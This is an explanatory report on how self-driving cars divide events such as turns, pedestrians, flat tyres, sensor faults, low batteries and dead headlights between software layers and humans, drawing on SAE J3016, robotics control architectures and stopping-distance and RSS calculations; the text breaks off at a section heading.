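# Which events a self-driving car handles itself and which need a human

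## The driving task, the levels of automation and the events in question

A self-driving car uses a computer system, with input from cameras, radar and other sensors, to do the driving for some or all of a trip. Some of the kinds now on public roads need a person behind the wheel who watches the road the whole time, while others carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Every kind still depends on people at some point, for example to change a tyre, so anyone who designs, regulates or rides in one has to know which events the car handles itself and which need a human.

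A self-driving car crossing a city at dusk might make a left turn, encounter a pedestrian stepping out from between two parked vans, get a flat tyre, have a sensor fail, run low on battery and lose a headlight. All six are unlikely to happen on one trip, but each is ordinary on its own. They call for very different responses, from immediate hard braking for the pedestrian to a new bulb for the headlight.

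One proposal, which is not a standard, divides the six events among two layers of the car's system and a human. The turn and the pedestrian go to a *reactive layer*, the fast control loop that follows a path, turns, brakes and avoids people and objects. The flat tyre and the failed sensor go to a *procedural layer*, which recognises a known fault and carries out a response engineers prepared in advance. The low battery and the dead headlight go to a human, roughly because they can wait for one.

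The human a self-driving car needs could be a driver with hands near the wheel, a passenger asleep in the back, an operator in an office or a mechanic. Which of these people is available depends on how much of the driving the car's makers have automated. Engineers have fairly exact terms for the degree of automation.

### What counts as driving

Most of the vocabulary comes from J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which SAE International, an association of engineers, wrote with ISO, the international standards body. J3016 defines terms and categories but imposes no requirements, and a car is not unsafe merely because it doesn't fit one of the categories.

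Its central term is the *dynamic driving task*, the moment-to-moment work of driving. SAE International breaks this into six parts:

- steering
- speeding up and slowing down
- watching the surroundings, which includes recognising what is there and preparing a response
- carrying out that response
- planning manoeuvres
- making the car noticeable, by lights, horn and signals

The dynamic driving task excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel. J3016 takes this boundary from a 1985 scheme by J. A. Michon, who split driving into strategic effort (planning the trip), tactical effort (choosing a speed, deciding to overtake) and operational effort (the split-second corrections that keep a car in its lane). The task covers only the tactical and operational parts.

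Handling the turn and the pedestrian is clearly part of the driving task. Handling the low battery mostly isn't, since breaking off a trip to charge is a decision about where to go and when. SAE International treats such strategic decisions as the user's, but it also notes that a ride-hailing or delivery fleet may automate timing, routes and even the choice of destination, so a human doesn't necessarily have to make them. The headlight is harder to classify, because using the lights is part of driving but a dead bulb is a fault in the vehicle.

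An *automated driving system* is the hardware and software that together perform the whole dynamic driving task while switched on. This definition excludes a lot of familiar equipment, such as automatic emergency braking, which steps in for a moment and then leaves the driver to carry on. An automated driving system brakes for a pedestrian as part of the driving task.

No automated driving system on the road today works everywhere. Each is designed for particular roads, weather, speeds and other conditions, which together are called its *operational design domain*. J3016 gives the example of a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The limits of a domain can be unclear in practice. A motorway system that needs visible lane lines may be able to use its digital map or follow the car in front through a short stretch of worn paint,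 but not a longer one.

The *fallback* is the response when the system or the vehicle fails, or when the car leaves its design domain. Either someone takes over the driving or the car comes to a safe stop. The *minimal risk condition* is that stop, a stable, stationary state in which a crash is less likely. It can mean anything from halting in the lane to returning to the depot. SAE International stresses that driving and performing the fallback are separate abilities, so a system can drive well in traffic and still be unable to perform the fallback reliably.

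A fault calls for a fallback only if it stops the system from driving reliably. In one example from J3016, the glass falls out of a door mirror on a motorway. The system drives as well as before, and nobody in the car needs to notice. A burst tyre does call for a fallback, as does the loss of a sensor that the system cannot drive reliably without. J3016 has no example of a dead headlight. By this test, whether it calls for a fallback seems to depend on the time of day, because the fault changes little at noon but may matter a great deal on an unlit road at night.

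### Levels 2, 3 and 4

J3016 defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (a system that can drive anywhere a typically skilled person could). The six events involve levels 2, 3 and 4, which differ, for this report's purposes, in who does three jobs.

| Level | Who watches the road | Who performs the fallback | Who checks before the trip that the car is fit to drive |
|---|---|---|---|
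| 2 | The driver | The driver | No such role listed |
| 3 | The automated driving system | A person who must be ready to act | The driver, before switching the system on |
| 4 | The automated driving system | The automated driving system | The driver, or the dispatcher who sends the car out |

At level 2 the car both steers and controls its speed, but it can miss things, so the driver has to supervise it continuously. At level 3 the system does all the driving within its design domain. The person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but must be qualified to drive and able to respond when needed. SAE International calls this person a fallback-ready user. At level 4 the system also performs the fallback, and everyone in the car is a passenger while the system is on.

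The pre-trip check gets much less attention than the other two jobs, but it bears directly on lights, tyres and charge. For levels 3 and 4, SAE International's J3016 gives a human the task of verifying "operational readiness" before anyone engages the system. In a fleet without drivers, this task falls to the dispatching organisation. J3016 describes a group of level 4 vehicles on a closed campus, where the dispatcher verifies that each vehicle is ready, switches its system on, and switches it off at the end of service. It does not specify what the check includes. It lists no such check at level 2, presumably because a driver is there throughout and has the ordinary duty to keep the car *roadworthy*, meaning legally and technically fit to be on the road. J3016 therefore gives some support for leaving a dead headlight to a human if it failed before the trip, but not if it fails during the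 trip.

The level applies to whichever feature is switched on, so one car may offer a level 2 feature on country roads and a level 3 feature in motorway jams. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, and no test measures it. A person who falls asleep while a level 3 feature is driving is therefore still the "fallback-ready user" in J3016's terms, even though they are not ready to take over.

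### One flat tyre, three answers

Who has to deal with a flat tyre depends on the level of automation. At level 2, the driver is already supervising and has to deal with it from the first wobble.

For level 3, SAE International works through almost exactly this case. The system is driving in stop-and-go traffic when the left front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left. The person in the driver's seat feels the pull, takes the wheel and steers onto the shoulder. The system may have given no warning at all. The behaviour of the car counts as warning enough, and J3016 expects the person to be receptive to it, which is a weaker demand than watching for it. (Someone who hears a fire alarm, in the comparison J3016 uses, need not have been monitoring the alarm.)

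When a sensor fails in a level 3 car, for example a radar that stops detecting objects reliably, the system issues a *request to intervene*, slows the car, and keeps driving for several seconds while the person gets ready to take over. If nobody responds, some cars bring themselves to a controlled stop in the lane with the hazard lamps on.

At level 4 nobody in the car has to do anything. SAE International's J3016 gives no example of a burst tyre at level 4, but it describes how cars at levels 2 and 4 handle a faulty brake caliper, which also pulls the car to one side. At level 2, the driver notices the drift and either corrects it or turns the driving feature off. At level 4, the system detects the drift, steers against it and continues in a restricted "limp-home" mode until it reaches a minimal risk condition. By the same reasoning, a level 4 car with a burst tyre has to bring itself to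 a safe stop.

The newest edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), appeared on 20 September 2026. Its plain-language summaries of the levels make the same point more directly. At level 3, a human has to drive "following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction". At level 4, human driving is "not needed to mitigate risk". SAE International warns that these summaries are not the definitions, but they fit the two level 3 cases above fairly well, because the failed radar produces the alert and the burst tyre is the evident malfunction.

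The proposed division is therefore right about the flat tyre at level 4, more or less by definition, but wrong or at best half right at level 3. A level 3 car may well have a prepared response and be able to pull over by itself when there is a clear shoulder beside it. But SAE International denies that such a car can do so every time, which is why a person has to stay ready. The same applies to the failed sensor. Any rule that assigns these faults to a layer of software has to specify the level it is meant for.

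### Where the human is

A self-driving car with a flat tyre can stop safely at the side of the road, but someone still has to come and deal with the tyre. In the proposal, the human can be in any of three places.

A person in the car may be a driver, a fallback-ready user or a passenger. A *takeover* is when that person resumes driving, either on request or on their own initiative. Some level 4 cars have a steering wheel and may offer a passenger the chance to take over, but safety cannot depend on the passenger accepting.

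A person at a remote desk can either assist the car or drive it. In *remote assistance*, the person answers a question or suggests a path, and the car still does the driving. SAE International gives the example of a car that stops for an object that appears too big to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the system it can proceed. In *remote driving*, the person steers and brakes the car in real time.

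The distinction affects the level of automation because if a service ever relies on a remote person to perform the fallback, its system is level 3, even with nobody in the driver's seat. That person would also have to be receptive to evident faults in the vehicle, and it is hard to see how someone in an office would feel a tyre fail. A level 4 vehicle can still be driven remotely once the danger is over. In one J3016 example, a delivery vehicle has a failure and parks itself at the side of a campus road, and a remote driver then brings it back to the yard. Remote assistance has become such a normal part of running driverless fleets that an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, issued guidance on training the people who do it for level 4 and 5 vehicles (AVSC, 2026).

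J3016 covers the roadside in the least detail. Its five categories of human user are driver, passenger, fallback-ready user, dispatcher and remote assistant, and none of them is a mechanic. Breakdowns and repairs appear only as items under fleet operations, and a level 4 fallback may end with the system summoning roadside assistance. Lawmakers have begun to address roadside work. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) describes a state law, Senate Bill 1246, that sets rules for where remote drivers work, how they are licensed, and the "local incident technicians" who attend on site. Most of the law becomes operative on 1 July 2028. A dead headlight still needs someone at the roadside or in a workshop, because a bulb can't be replaced remotely.

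### What runs at each level in late 2026

Level 2 systems come in cars that people buy and drive themselves. Some, such as Ford's BlueCruise, let drivers take their hands off the wheel under certain conditions. The motoring site Autotypos reports in *Τα «επίπεδα» που θα αλλάξουν δραματικά τον τρόπο που οδηγάμε* that BlueCruise is in use in Greece. Hands-free driving is easy to mistake for a higher level of automation. In October 2025, a Changan car in assisted mode on an expressway in Jiangxi, China, hit a broken-down semi-trailer in its lane, killing a family of three. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports that the official investigation named over-reliance on the system and distraction as the primary causes.

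The typical level 3 feature drives on motorways while the person behind the wheel does something else. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2026) sets requirements for these "motorway chauffeur systems", but the existence of a standard doesn't show how many cars have one. In China, a mandatory standard for levels 3 and 4 takes effect on 1 July 2027. Qazinform's *China releases safety standards for autonomous vehicles* reports that the standard requires level 3 cars to be able to monitor whether the driver is ready to take over. This partly addresses the problem of the fallback-ready user falling asleep.

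In late 2026, Level 4 mainly means robotaxis. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) starts its explanation of the levels with the robotaxis that the American company Waymo runs. Waymo's customers are passengers as J3016 defines the term, so they take no part in driving the car. When one of the six events goes beyond what the system can manage, someone outside the car has to deal with it.

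## How the three-way division is justified

No published work appears to assign exactly these six events to a reactive layer, a procedural layer and a human, so any justification has to come from related work. Two frameworks come close to this division. Both build on robotics research going back to the 1980s, which explains fairly well why a machine should have a fast layer and a layer of procedures, but much less well why a person should handle a low battery.

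### Reactions, rules and principles

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, asked how a regulator could certify a machine that makes its own decisions. They sort those decisions into three layers, partly because different layers need different methods of checking. The reactions layer consists of feedback loops that respond directly to the surroundings, as an aircraft's autopilot does. The rules layer explicitly describes required behaviour, such as the rules of the air. The principles layer contains general priorities for situations that no rule anticipates, or where obeying the rule would be a mistake. Their human example is a pilot's airmanship.

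Suppose an obstacle blocks the car's lane. The reactions layer stops the car before it hits the obstacle, and the rules layer keeps it from crossing into the oncoming lane. If the oncoming lane is clear, the principles layer may let the car break that rule and drive around the obstacle. Fisher and colleagues regard this separation of ordinary rule-following from justified rule-breaking as the new part of their framework.

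Only the reactions layer matches the proposed division closely. A prepared response to a flat tyre is a kind of rule, and Fisher and colleagues do handle some faults with rules. In their simplest example, a robot vacuum cleaner switches off if it jams or overheats. For a car, though, they put failures in the principles layer, alongside aggressive road users and other unexpected events. One principle they suggest is that a car with a problem should move safely to an approved parking area. They presumably treat the car differently because switching off on a motorway could kill someone, while a vacuum cleaner can switch off harmlessly.

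The mismatch is greatest at the highest layer, which Fisher and colleagues reserve for the hardest cases, those nobody foresaw. In the proposal, the human handles a low battery and a dead headlight, which are among the most foreseeable faults, and there is no obvious place for an event that nobody foresaw.

In 2020, Fisher and colleagues wrote that the "driverless" cars of the time essentially had only the reactions layer, which followed the lane and controlled the speed. The human driver was responsible for obeying the rules of the road and coping with failures. That is still a fair description of a level 2 car, but a robotaxi has no driver, so the car does both jobs itself, at least until it has stopped.

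The results have been mixed. Researchers can build traffic law into a driving program, and *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes several programs that applied the UK's rules while driving a simulated car. On real streets, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a robotaxi that failed to yield to a fire truck crossing on a red light with its siren and lights on. Cars have also handled abnormal conditions unevenly. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reports that driverless cars stopped abruptly where they were during a power outage, and human drivers had to swerve around them. The paper argues that the cars' fallback responses can prioritize the risk to the vehicle and neglect how people nearby will react. Fisher and colleagues had in mind a stop in an approved parking area, not in the middle of traffic.

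### The car's surroundings and the car itself

In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), Sifakis, a computer scientist at the Verimag laboratory in France, instead divides a machine's environment in two. The World is everything outside the machine, including roads, weather, traffic law and other road users. The Self is the machine's own hardware, software and knowledge. A perception module builds a picture of the World, a reactive module responds to changes in it, and a proactive module monitors the Self.

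For a car, the Self includes the battery level, the tyre pressure and the condition of the sensors and software. Sifakis calls the requirements on these things "operating conditions". The car can pursue the aims of its trip only if these conditions hold.

Sifakis gives the example of a low battery, which the car handles without human involvement. When the charge falls below 15%, the proactive module detects that an operating condition has failed. It lists the goals that could restore the charge, such as recharging at station A, recharging at station B or returning to base. It discards any goal that the car cannot physically achieve or that the rules forbid, and picks the best of the rest, for example the one that causes the least delay. The reactive module then drives the car to the chosen location, as it would to any other destination.

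A flat tyre or a failed sensor would start the same process. Sifakis gives less detail about these, noting only that a car with a failed sensor must adapt or undergo repair. If no available goal could restore the condition, the process stops and the car forms no intention to correct the fault. A dead headlight may be such a case, unless driving to a workshop counts as a goal.

Sifakis's scheme therefore puts the turn and the pedestrian in one module and all four faults in the other. The proposed division also separates the turn and the pedestrian from the faults, but it then splits the faults, assigning two to software and two to a person. Nothing in Sifakis's scheme supports splitting the faults.

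The proposal uses "reactive" for a fast control loop, while Sifakis uses it more broadly. His reactive module predicts how other road users may move, consults traffic law and plans several steps ahead, so it covers both the reactions layer and the rules layer of Fisher and colleagues. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, the car has to decide who has priority and whether a gap is long enough, as well as steer. So either the proposal's reactive layer has to do more than its name suggests, or even the turn involves more than one layer.

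Sifakis offers all this as a theoretical model and does not prescribe an implementation. Safety-critical tasks need failure rates of around 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in 100 million hours of operation, and Sifakis says AI components cannot yet reach that. *Agentic Vehicles for Human-Centered Mobility* (2025) suggests that vehicles may come to monitor their own battery, engine and sensors, and adapt before a problem becomes pressing. Both works support the idea that the car should look after its battery, but neither shows how well cars do it.

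### Where the layers came from

Until about 1985, most researchers built robot control systems to sense, plan and act in sequence. Gat (1998) recounts in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that planning took so long that the world could change before the plan was ready. In 1986 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed an alternative called subsumption, which replaced plans with layers of simple behaviours that tied sensors fairly directly to motors. A higher behaviour could override a lower one by inserting new information into the lower one's connections, according to the book chapter *Autonomous Systems Architectures*.

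Robots of this kind moved around laboratories quickly without hitting things, but they struggled with longer tasks. The most ambitious, Herbert, fetched soda cans in an office, but Gat found no record of it ever doing so flawlessly.

Around 1990, at least three research groups independently reached much the same compromise. They kept a fast controller and a slow planner, and put between them a sequencer, which chooses the behaviour that the controller should run next. Gat explains the split by what each part remembers. The controller works from current sensor readings and stores almost nothing, so little can go out of date. The sequencer keeps track of what has already happened, and the planner makes predictions. Speed is another reason for the split. *Hierarchical Control*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, points out that a single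 reasoning engine in charge of everything would be too slow to avoid obstacles.

Gat also requires control algorithms to detect when they have failed, so that the sequencer can respond. Engineers can write such algorithms, although nobody can write ones that never fail on a real robot. The proposal needs the same link between its layers, because a flat-tyre procedure can start only after something detects that the steering no longer has its usual effect.

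The procedural layer has a closer ancestor in the Procedural Reasoning System, which researchers at SRI International in California developed in the 1980s. It stores facts, goals and a library of procedures, each of which pairs a series of steps with the conditions that trigger it. Georgeff and Lansky (1987), in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, used it to control a robot called Flakey in a space station scenario. In the scenario, much of which Flakey performed, the robot is on its way to fetch a wrench when it detects a warning light for a faulty jet. It breaks off the errand to deal with the jet, then goes back for the wrench.

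Georgeff and Ingrand's *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning* applies the system to the space shuttle's manoeuvring thrusters. They encoded malfunction procedures from the shuttle's manuals and tested them on a simulator. In one case, a tank has two pressure gauges, and one jams at 170 psi while the other correctly reads 245. The low reading sets off a false alarm. A program that answered a request for the tank's pressure before checking the gauges would average the two readings and report 207. To prevent this, the program gives checks on suspect instruments priority over requests that depend on them. It waits a few seconds in case the mismatch passes, finds which gauge is outside normal limits, ignores that gauge and reports 245.

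The shuttle program diagnosed the problem and chose the response, but it could not move the valve switches itself. To close a valve, it prompted an astronaut to move the switch, then checked an indicator to confirm that the valve had closed.

These layers describe functions, and the code in a real car may be structured differently, which is partly why Fisher and colleagues chose the word "framework". In *Complex self-driving behaviors emerging from affordance competition in layered control architectures*, Da Lio, Cherubini and colleagues report that almost all self-driving software still follows the sense-plan-act pattern. In their simulated car, possible actions compete and the most valuable one wins. One option is to use any drivable part of the road, legal or not, but its priority is so low that it wins only when the car must break the law to avoid an accident. The car thus uses a single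 competition for tasks that Fisher and colleagues divide among three layers.

### Four criteria

Four criteria could justify giving an event to a particular layer or to a person: how much time there is, whether engineers can write the response in advance, whether the car can physically carry it out, and who has the authority to decide. Each criterion has some basis in these works, but no single work lists all four.

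The car needs a fast controller because some events leave too little time for a person to respond. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 14 metres every second, so a remote operator can't help when a pedestrian steps out just ahead. But an event that leaves plenty of time doesn't necessarily need a human.

The Procedural Reasoning System depends on responses written in advance. Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020) argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that designers can never write one for every event, because people keep inventing things, cars end up in unfamiliar places, and faults that engineers considered separately can happen together. They open with a picture from Japan in 2011 of motorists turning round and driving away from a tsunami. Their remedies include very general rules, such as slowing down when the system cannot understand what is happening, and asking for help. A prepared response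 can therefore range from a detailed checklist to a vague instruction.

The criterion of physical means separates deciding what to do from being able to do it. It is clearest in the shuttle example, and Sifakis also applies it by having the proactive module discard goals the car can't achieve.

Authority is the hardest of the four to pin down. *Reliable Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles* describes a driving program whose safe procedure is to hand control back to a human, because UK testing guidance makes the human operator responsible for safe operation. That works only if there is an operator who can take over. SAE International's definition of the driving task excludes decisions about the trip, which gives a person some claim to decide about charging stops. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, takes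 the broader view that every component of a car, from perception to control, has to track human reasons. On that view, human authority belongs throughout the system. Even braking for a pedestrian reflects choices that engineers made beforehand about how cautious to be.

The table applies the criteria to the six events. The entries are rough judgements, and several depend on the car and the road.

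| Event | Time available | Can engineers write the response in advance? | Does the car have the means? | Who has the authority? | Proposed place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | Seconds, with warning from the route | Largely, though other traffic varies | Yes | The car, within traffic law | Reactive layer |
| Pedestrian | Often about a second | Only in general terms: brake, avoid | Yes, within the limits of its brakes and tyres | The car, since nobody else can act in time | Reactive layer |
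| Flat tyre | Seconds to steady the car, longer to park it | Yes for stopping, though the safe place varies | To stop, yes; to change the wheel, no | The car to stop; the owner or operator to resume | Procedural layer |
| Failed sensor | Seconds, or longer if other sensors can cover | Yes, for known faults | To slow or stop, yes; to replace the part, no | The car to stop; the owner or operator to resume | Procedural layer |
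| Low battery | Usually many minutes | Yes | To reach a charger, yes; to plug in, usually not | The traveller or the fleet operator | Human |
| Dead headlight | Plenty at noon, little on a dark road | Yes | To stop or avoid dark roads, yes; to change the bulb, no | The owner or operator, within the law | Human |

The turn and the pedestrian meet every criterion for the car to handle them itself, except that it is doubtful how fully engineers can write the response in advance. The other four rows are less clear-cut. The flat tyre, the failed sensor and the dead headlight have nearly the same pattern, in which the car can bring itself to safety but cannot repair itself. Yet the proposal puts the headlight in a different category from the other two.

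### One event, four stages

Much of the untidiness comes from treating each fault as a single job. Handling a fault involves up to four stages: detecting it, making the situation safe, repairing it and clearing the car to resume. Different parties may be suited to each stage.

| Fault | Detect | Make safe | Repair | Clear to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat tyre | The car, from tyre pressure or a pull to one side | The car, using both layers | A person at the roadside or in a workshop | A person who has checked the wheel |
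| Failed sensor | The car, by comparing sensors | The car, by slowing, stopping or relying on other sensors | Sometimes the car, by a restart; otherwise a workshop | The car's self-test, probably with an operator's approval |
| Low battery | The car | The car, by driving to a charger or parking | A charger, usually with a person to plug it in | The car, from its charge level |
| Dead headlight | The car, if it monitors its lamps; otherwise a person | The car, by stopping or keeping to lit roads | A person | A person, or a lamp check by the car |

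A single event can need more than one layer. The procedural layer, for example, handles only part of the response to a flat tyre. In the first second or so, the reactive layer has to hold the car straight against the pull of the tyre. The procedural layer then recognises the fault, turns on the hazard lights and looks for somewhere to stop, while the reactive layer continues to steer and avoid other traffic. After that, the car waits for a person with a spare wheel.

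Assigning a dead headlight to a human achieves little if the car can't detect it, because the human may never hear about it. A driver might notice a worn tyre or a dim lamp while walking up to the car, but a driverless car may go a whole day without anyone checking it for faults. *Developing a Taxonomy of Elements Adversarial to Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that responsibility for maintaining a shared vehicle may fall to several parties, many of whom cannot readily inspect it. It therefore recommends continual sensing and alerts.

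Deciding whether the car may resume driving can matter even for an event that seems to belong wholly to the reactive layer. Turns and most braking for pedestrians need no further handling once the car has completed them. But *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a case in which another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, struck the pedestrian, and then moved again without first establishing where the injured person was, dragging them along.

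Hard braking belonged in the fast control loop. Deciding whether it was safe to move again was slower, and there was a strong case for asking a person.

### The flat tyre and the low battery

The stages make it possible to test the proposal's weakest point, which is that it assigns a flat tyre to the machine but a low battery to a person. In Sifakis's account, the car responds to a low battery by setting itself a goal to recharge. If the proposal is right, at least one of the four criteria should give more reason to involve a person for a low battery than for a flat tyre.

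A flat tyre needs a response within seconds, whereas a battery runs down slowly enough for someone to answer a message. This difference is probably the intuition behind the proposal. But it shows only that a person could handle the low battery, and the car could use the same time to compare charging stations. Waiting for a person also uses up that time, and if nobody responds, the car eventually runs out of charge and is stranded.

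Engineers can write responses to both a low battery and a mechanical failure in advance, which favours leaving both to the car. The case is, if anything, stronger for the battery, because the car can measure its charge, engineers can set a threshold, and there are few possible responses. Mechanical failures vary more. *Autonomous Systems* (2018), an earlier paper by Sifakis, takes "vehicle failure" from a list of pre-crash situations and notes that finding recovery policies for it needs further, complex analysis, because the right policy depends on the conditions. For example, a burst tyre on a bend in the rain needs a different response from a slow puncture in a car park.

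What a car can physically do also counts against the proposal. A car can drive itself to a charger when its battery is low, but it can't change the wheel when it has a flat tyre. In an example from Fisher and colleagues, even a robot vacuum cleaner follows an infrared beam back to its dock when its power runs low, and it needs a person only if it gets stuck or runs out completely. The comparison isn't perfect, because the vacuum cleaner's dock connects by itself and most car chargers need someone to plug in the cable. That is a reason to have a person plug in the cable, but not to have a person decide whether to charge.

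Authority is the only criterion that can support the proposal. Stopping for a flat tyre is a safety response, and it would be odd for a car to ask permission. But a charging stop changes the trip, and a traveller with a train to catch may prefer to go straight to the station and charge afterwards. In a privately owned car, that choice seems to be the traveller's, as long as the battery will last. The argument is weaker for a robotaxi, because a fleet operator can automate such decisions and prevent a car with too little charge from accepting a passenger.

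## Trajectory, turns and pedestrians: the reactive layer

The main reason to leave turns and pedestrians to the car is that its control loop can respond in a fraction of a second. But how well that response works depends heavily on how fast the car was already going when the pedestrian appeared, and that speed was set by a slower decision.

### One cycle of the loop

In the conventional design, the software repeats five steps many times a second.

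The first step is sensing. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance by timing laser pulses) repeatedly capture the car's surroundings. A spinning lidar typically rotates about ten times a second. A neural network then detects the vehicles, people and other objects.

The second step, tracking, matches the objects in one picture with those in the previous one. A single lidar scan can show something the size of a child beside a parked van, but the software needs at least two scans to estimate its direction and speed. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second moves only 14 cm between scans. When a pedestrian first comes into view, the software can therefore locate them but has very little information about their direction.

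In the third step, prediction, the software works out several paths that each road user might take over the next few seconds and how likely each one is. In the fourth, it chooses the car's trajectory, which is a path with a time attached to each point. It scores possible trajectories for collision risk, legality, comfort and progress.

The last step turns the chosen trajectory into steering, braking and motor commands. It usually runs fastest, often around 100 times a second compared with about ten for planning, because wind, slopes and worn tarmac push the car off its path between plans.

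These are typical rates, and they vary from car to car. A car running ten cycles a second can take longer than a tenth of a second to react, because information has to pass through every step before the brakes come on. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) timed parts of Apollo 5.0, an open-source driving program from the Chinese company Baidu. Picking objects out of the sensor data took 69 milliseconds on average and 129 at worst. At 13.4 metres per second (30 mph), a car travels 1.7 metres in 129 milliseconds. Current robotaxis may well have shorter delays.

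### Turning across traffic

When a car follows a lane, the loop mostly corrects small errors. The car compares its position with the middle of the lane, steers back towards it and keeps its distance from the vehicle in front. If the software's estimates are uncertain, the car can usually slow down without creating a new danger.

A turn across oncoming traffic is harder because a car that stops halfway may be in the path of an oncoming vehicle. Suppose the car needs four seconds to pull away and clear the opposite lane. An oncoming car at 13.4 metres per second covers about 54 metres in that time, so with a one-second margin the gap has to be nearly 70 metres. The turning car must estimate the speed of a vehicle that far away, perhaps with another car blocking part of the view, and predict whether it will keep that speed. It also has to check for people crossing the street it is about to enter.

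Sifakis describes this kind of situation as a game in which the car controls only its own moves. He also distinguishes goals that the car completes, such as finishing the turn, from goals that it must maintain throughout, such as avoiding collisions. A taxi that never turned would satisfy the second kind but could not take passengers where they want to go.

The crash record for these turns is encouraging but hard to interpret. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared crashes of driverless cars in the United States between 2021 and 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as in the national sample, depending on which crashes Jang counted. A smaller share doesn't prove a lower crash rate per mile. Jang also used a language model to sort the crashes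 by type from written descriptions, and the coded fields in the reports can't confirm the sorting for this type.

An earlier study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, which Jang cites, found that accidents while turning were about twice as frequent for automated vehicles as for human-driven ones. Its data mixed self-driving cars with driver-assistance systems, so its result isn't directly comparable with Jang's.

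### Models that learn the whole loop

The five steps are no longer always separate. An *end-to-end* model is one neural network, or several trained together, that turns sensor data into a trajectory. It learns mainly from recordings of human driving, often with further training in simulation. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, released in December 2025, produces a trajectory together with a written explanation of it.

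This approach especially blurs the line between prediction and planning, which depend on each other. An oncoming driver, for example, may slow down because the robotaxi has started to edge forward. The five-step design first predicts what the driver will do and then plans around the prediction, whereas a model trained on the whole task can learn the dependence from examples. Such a model may also use details that an explicit list of objects would leave out, such as a pedestrian's glance over the shoulder.

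Engineers find it harder to locate a mistake in an end-to-end model. If the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, they want to know whether it missed the person, predicted the wrong path or chose a bad response. Some of these models also output detected objects and predicted paths, which helps, but those outputs don't necessarily explain why the model chose that trajectory.

It isn't clear which way the industry is moving. Sifakis says car developers adopted end-to-end designs very early, and he sees a gradual shift to modular ones. That is hard to reconcile with Da Lio and colleagues' view that almost all self-driving software still senses, plans and acts in sequence. With either design, the car has to deal with the turn and the pedestrian in the same short time.

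### Response time and stopping distance

The distance a car needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t is the time before the brakes take effect and a is the rate at which it slows. The first term is the distance the car travels before braking begins, and the second is the distance it covers while braking.

At 13.4 metres per second, with braking of 7 metres per second squared (hard braking on a dry road), the second term is 12.8 metres for any driver. The first term depends on who responds. The table uses 0.2 seconds for the car and 1.75 seconds for a person reached over a network. The longer time covers both the delay in the video link and the person's reaction. Both times are assumptions chosen to illustrate the difference.

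| Speed | Braking alone | Total with 0.2 s response | Total with 1.75 s response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 m/s (17 mph) | 4.1 m | 5.6 m | 17.4 m |
| 13.4 m/s (30 mph) | 12.8 m | 15.5 m | 36.3 m |
| 20.1 m/s (45 mph) | 28.9 m | 32.9 m | 64.1 m |

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car doing 30 mph. With the shorter response time, the car stops more than four metres short of the pedestrian. With the longer one, it travels 23 metres before the brakes come on, so it hits the pedestrian at 30 mph.

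The car's response time is probably a little longer than the assumed 0.2 seconds. One lidar scan and Apollo's average time for finding objects would take up most of that, and the brakes take a moment to build up pressure. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure, because with a response time of half a second the car would still stop in just under 20 metres.

This is the main argument for keeping people out of the loop, though they can still set limits in advance, such as how fast the car may drive past a row of parked vans.

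### A rule for following distance

The same arithmetic underlies the best-known formal safety rule for self-driving cars, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driving-technology company Mobileye published in 2017. For a car following another in the same lane, RSS sets a minimum gap:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + a_acc ρ)²/(2 b_min) − v_f²/(2 b_max)

Here v_r is the speed of the rear car, v_f is the speed of the front car and ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time. The rule assumes an unlucky case in which the front car suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest braking expected of it. The rear car speeds up at a_acc for its whole response time, then brakes at only b_min, the gentlest braking the rule allows it. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last subtracts the distance the front car travels. If the result is negative,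 the minimum gap is zero.

If two cars are travelling at 13.4 metres per second, and a_acc is 2, b_min is 4 and b_max is 8 metres per second squared (again, these are assumptions), a response time of 0.2 seconds gives a minimum gap of about 15 metres, and 1.75 seconds gives about 51 metres. A remote driver who kept to the rule would have to leave so much room that other cars would keep pulling into it.

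When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. If it does, and the front car never brakes harder than b_max, the rear car provably never hits the front car.

The proof holds only if the values it assumes are right, and a front car that hits a wall stops far faster than any plausible b_max. Engineers can choose more cautious values, but then the car leaves larger gaps and holds up traffic. RSS also has a rule about taking care where visibility is poor, which applies to a pedestrian behind a van. For this rule, engineers have to decide how fast a hidden person might reasonably come out.

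RSS also assumes that the car has detected the vehicle in front, so it can't keep the car at a safe distance if detection fails.

### An independent check on the planner

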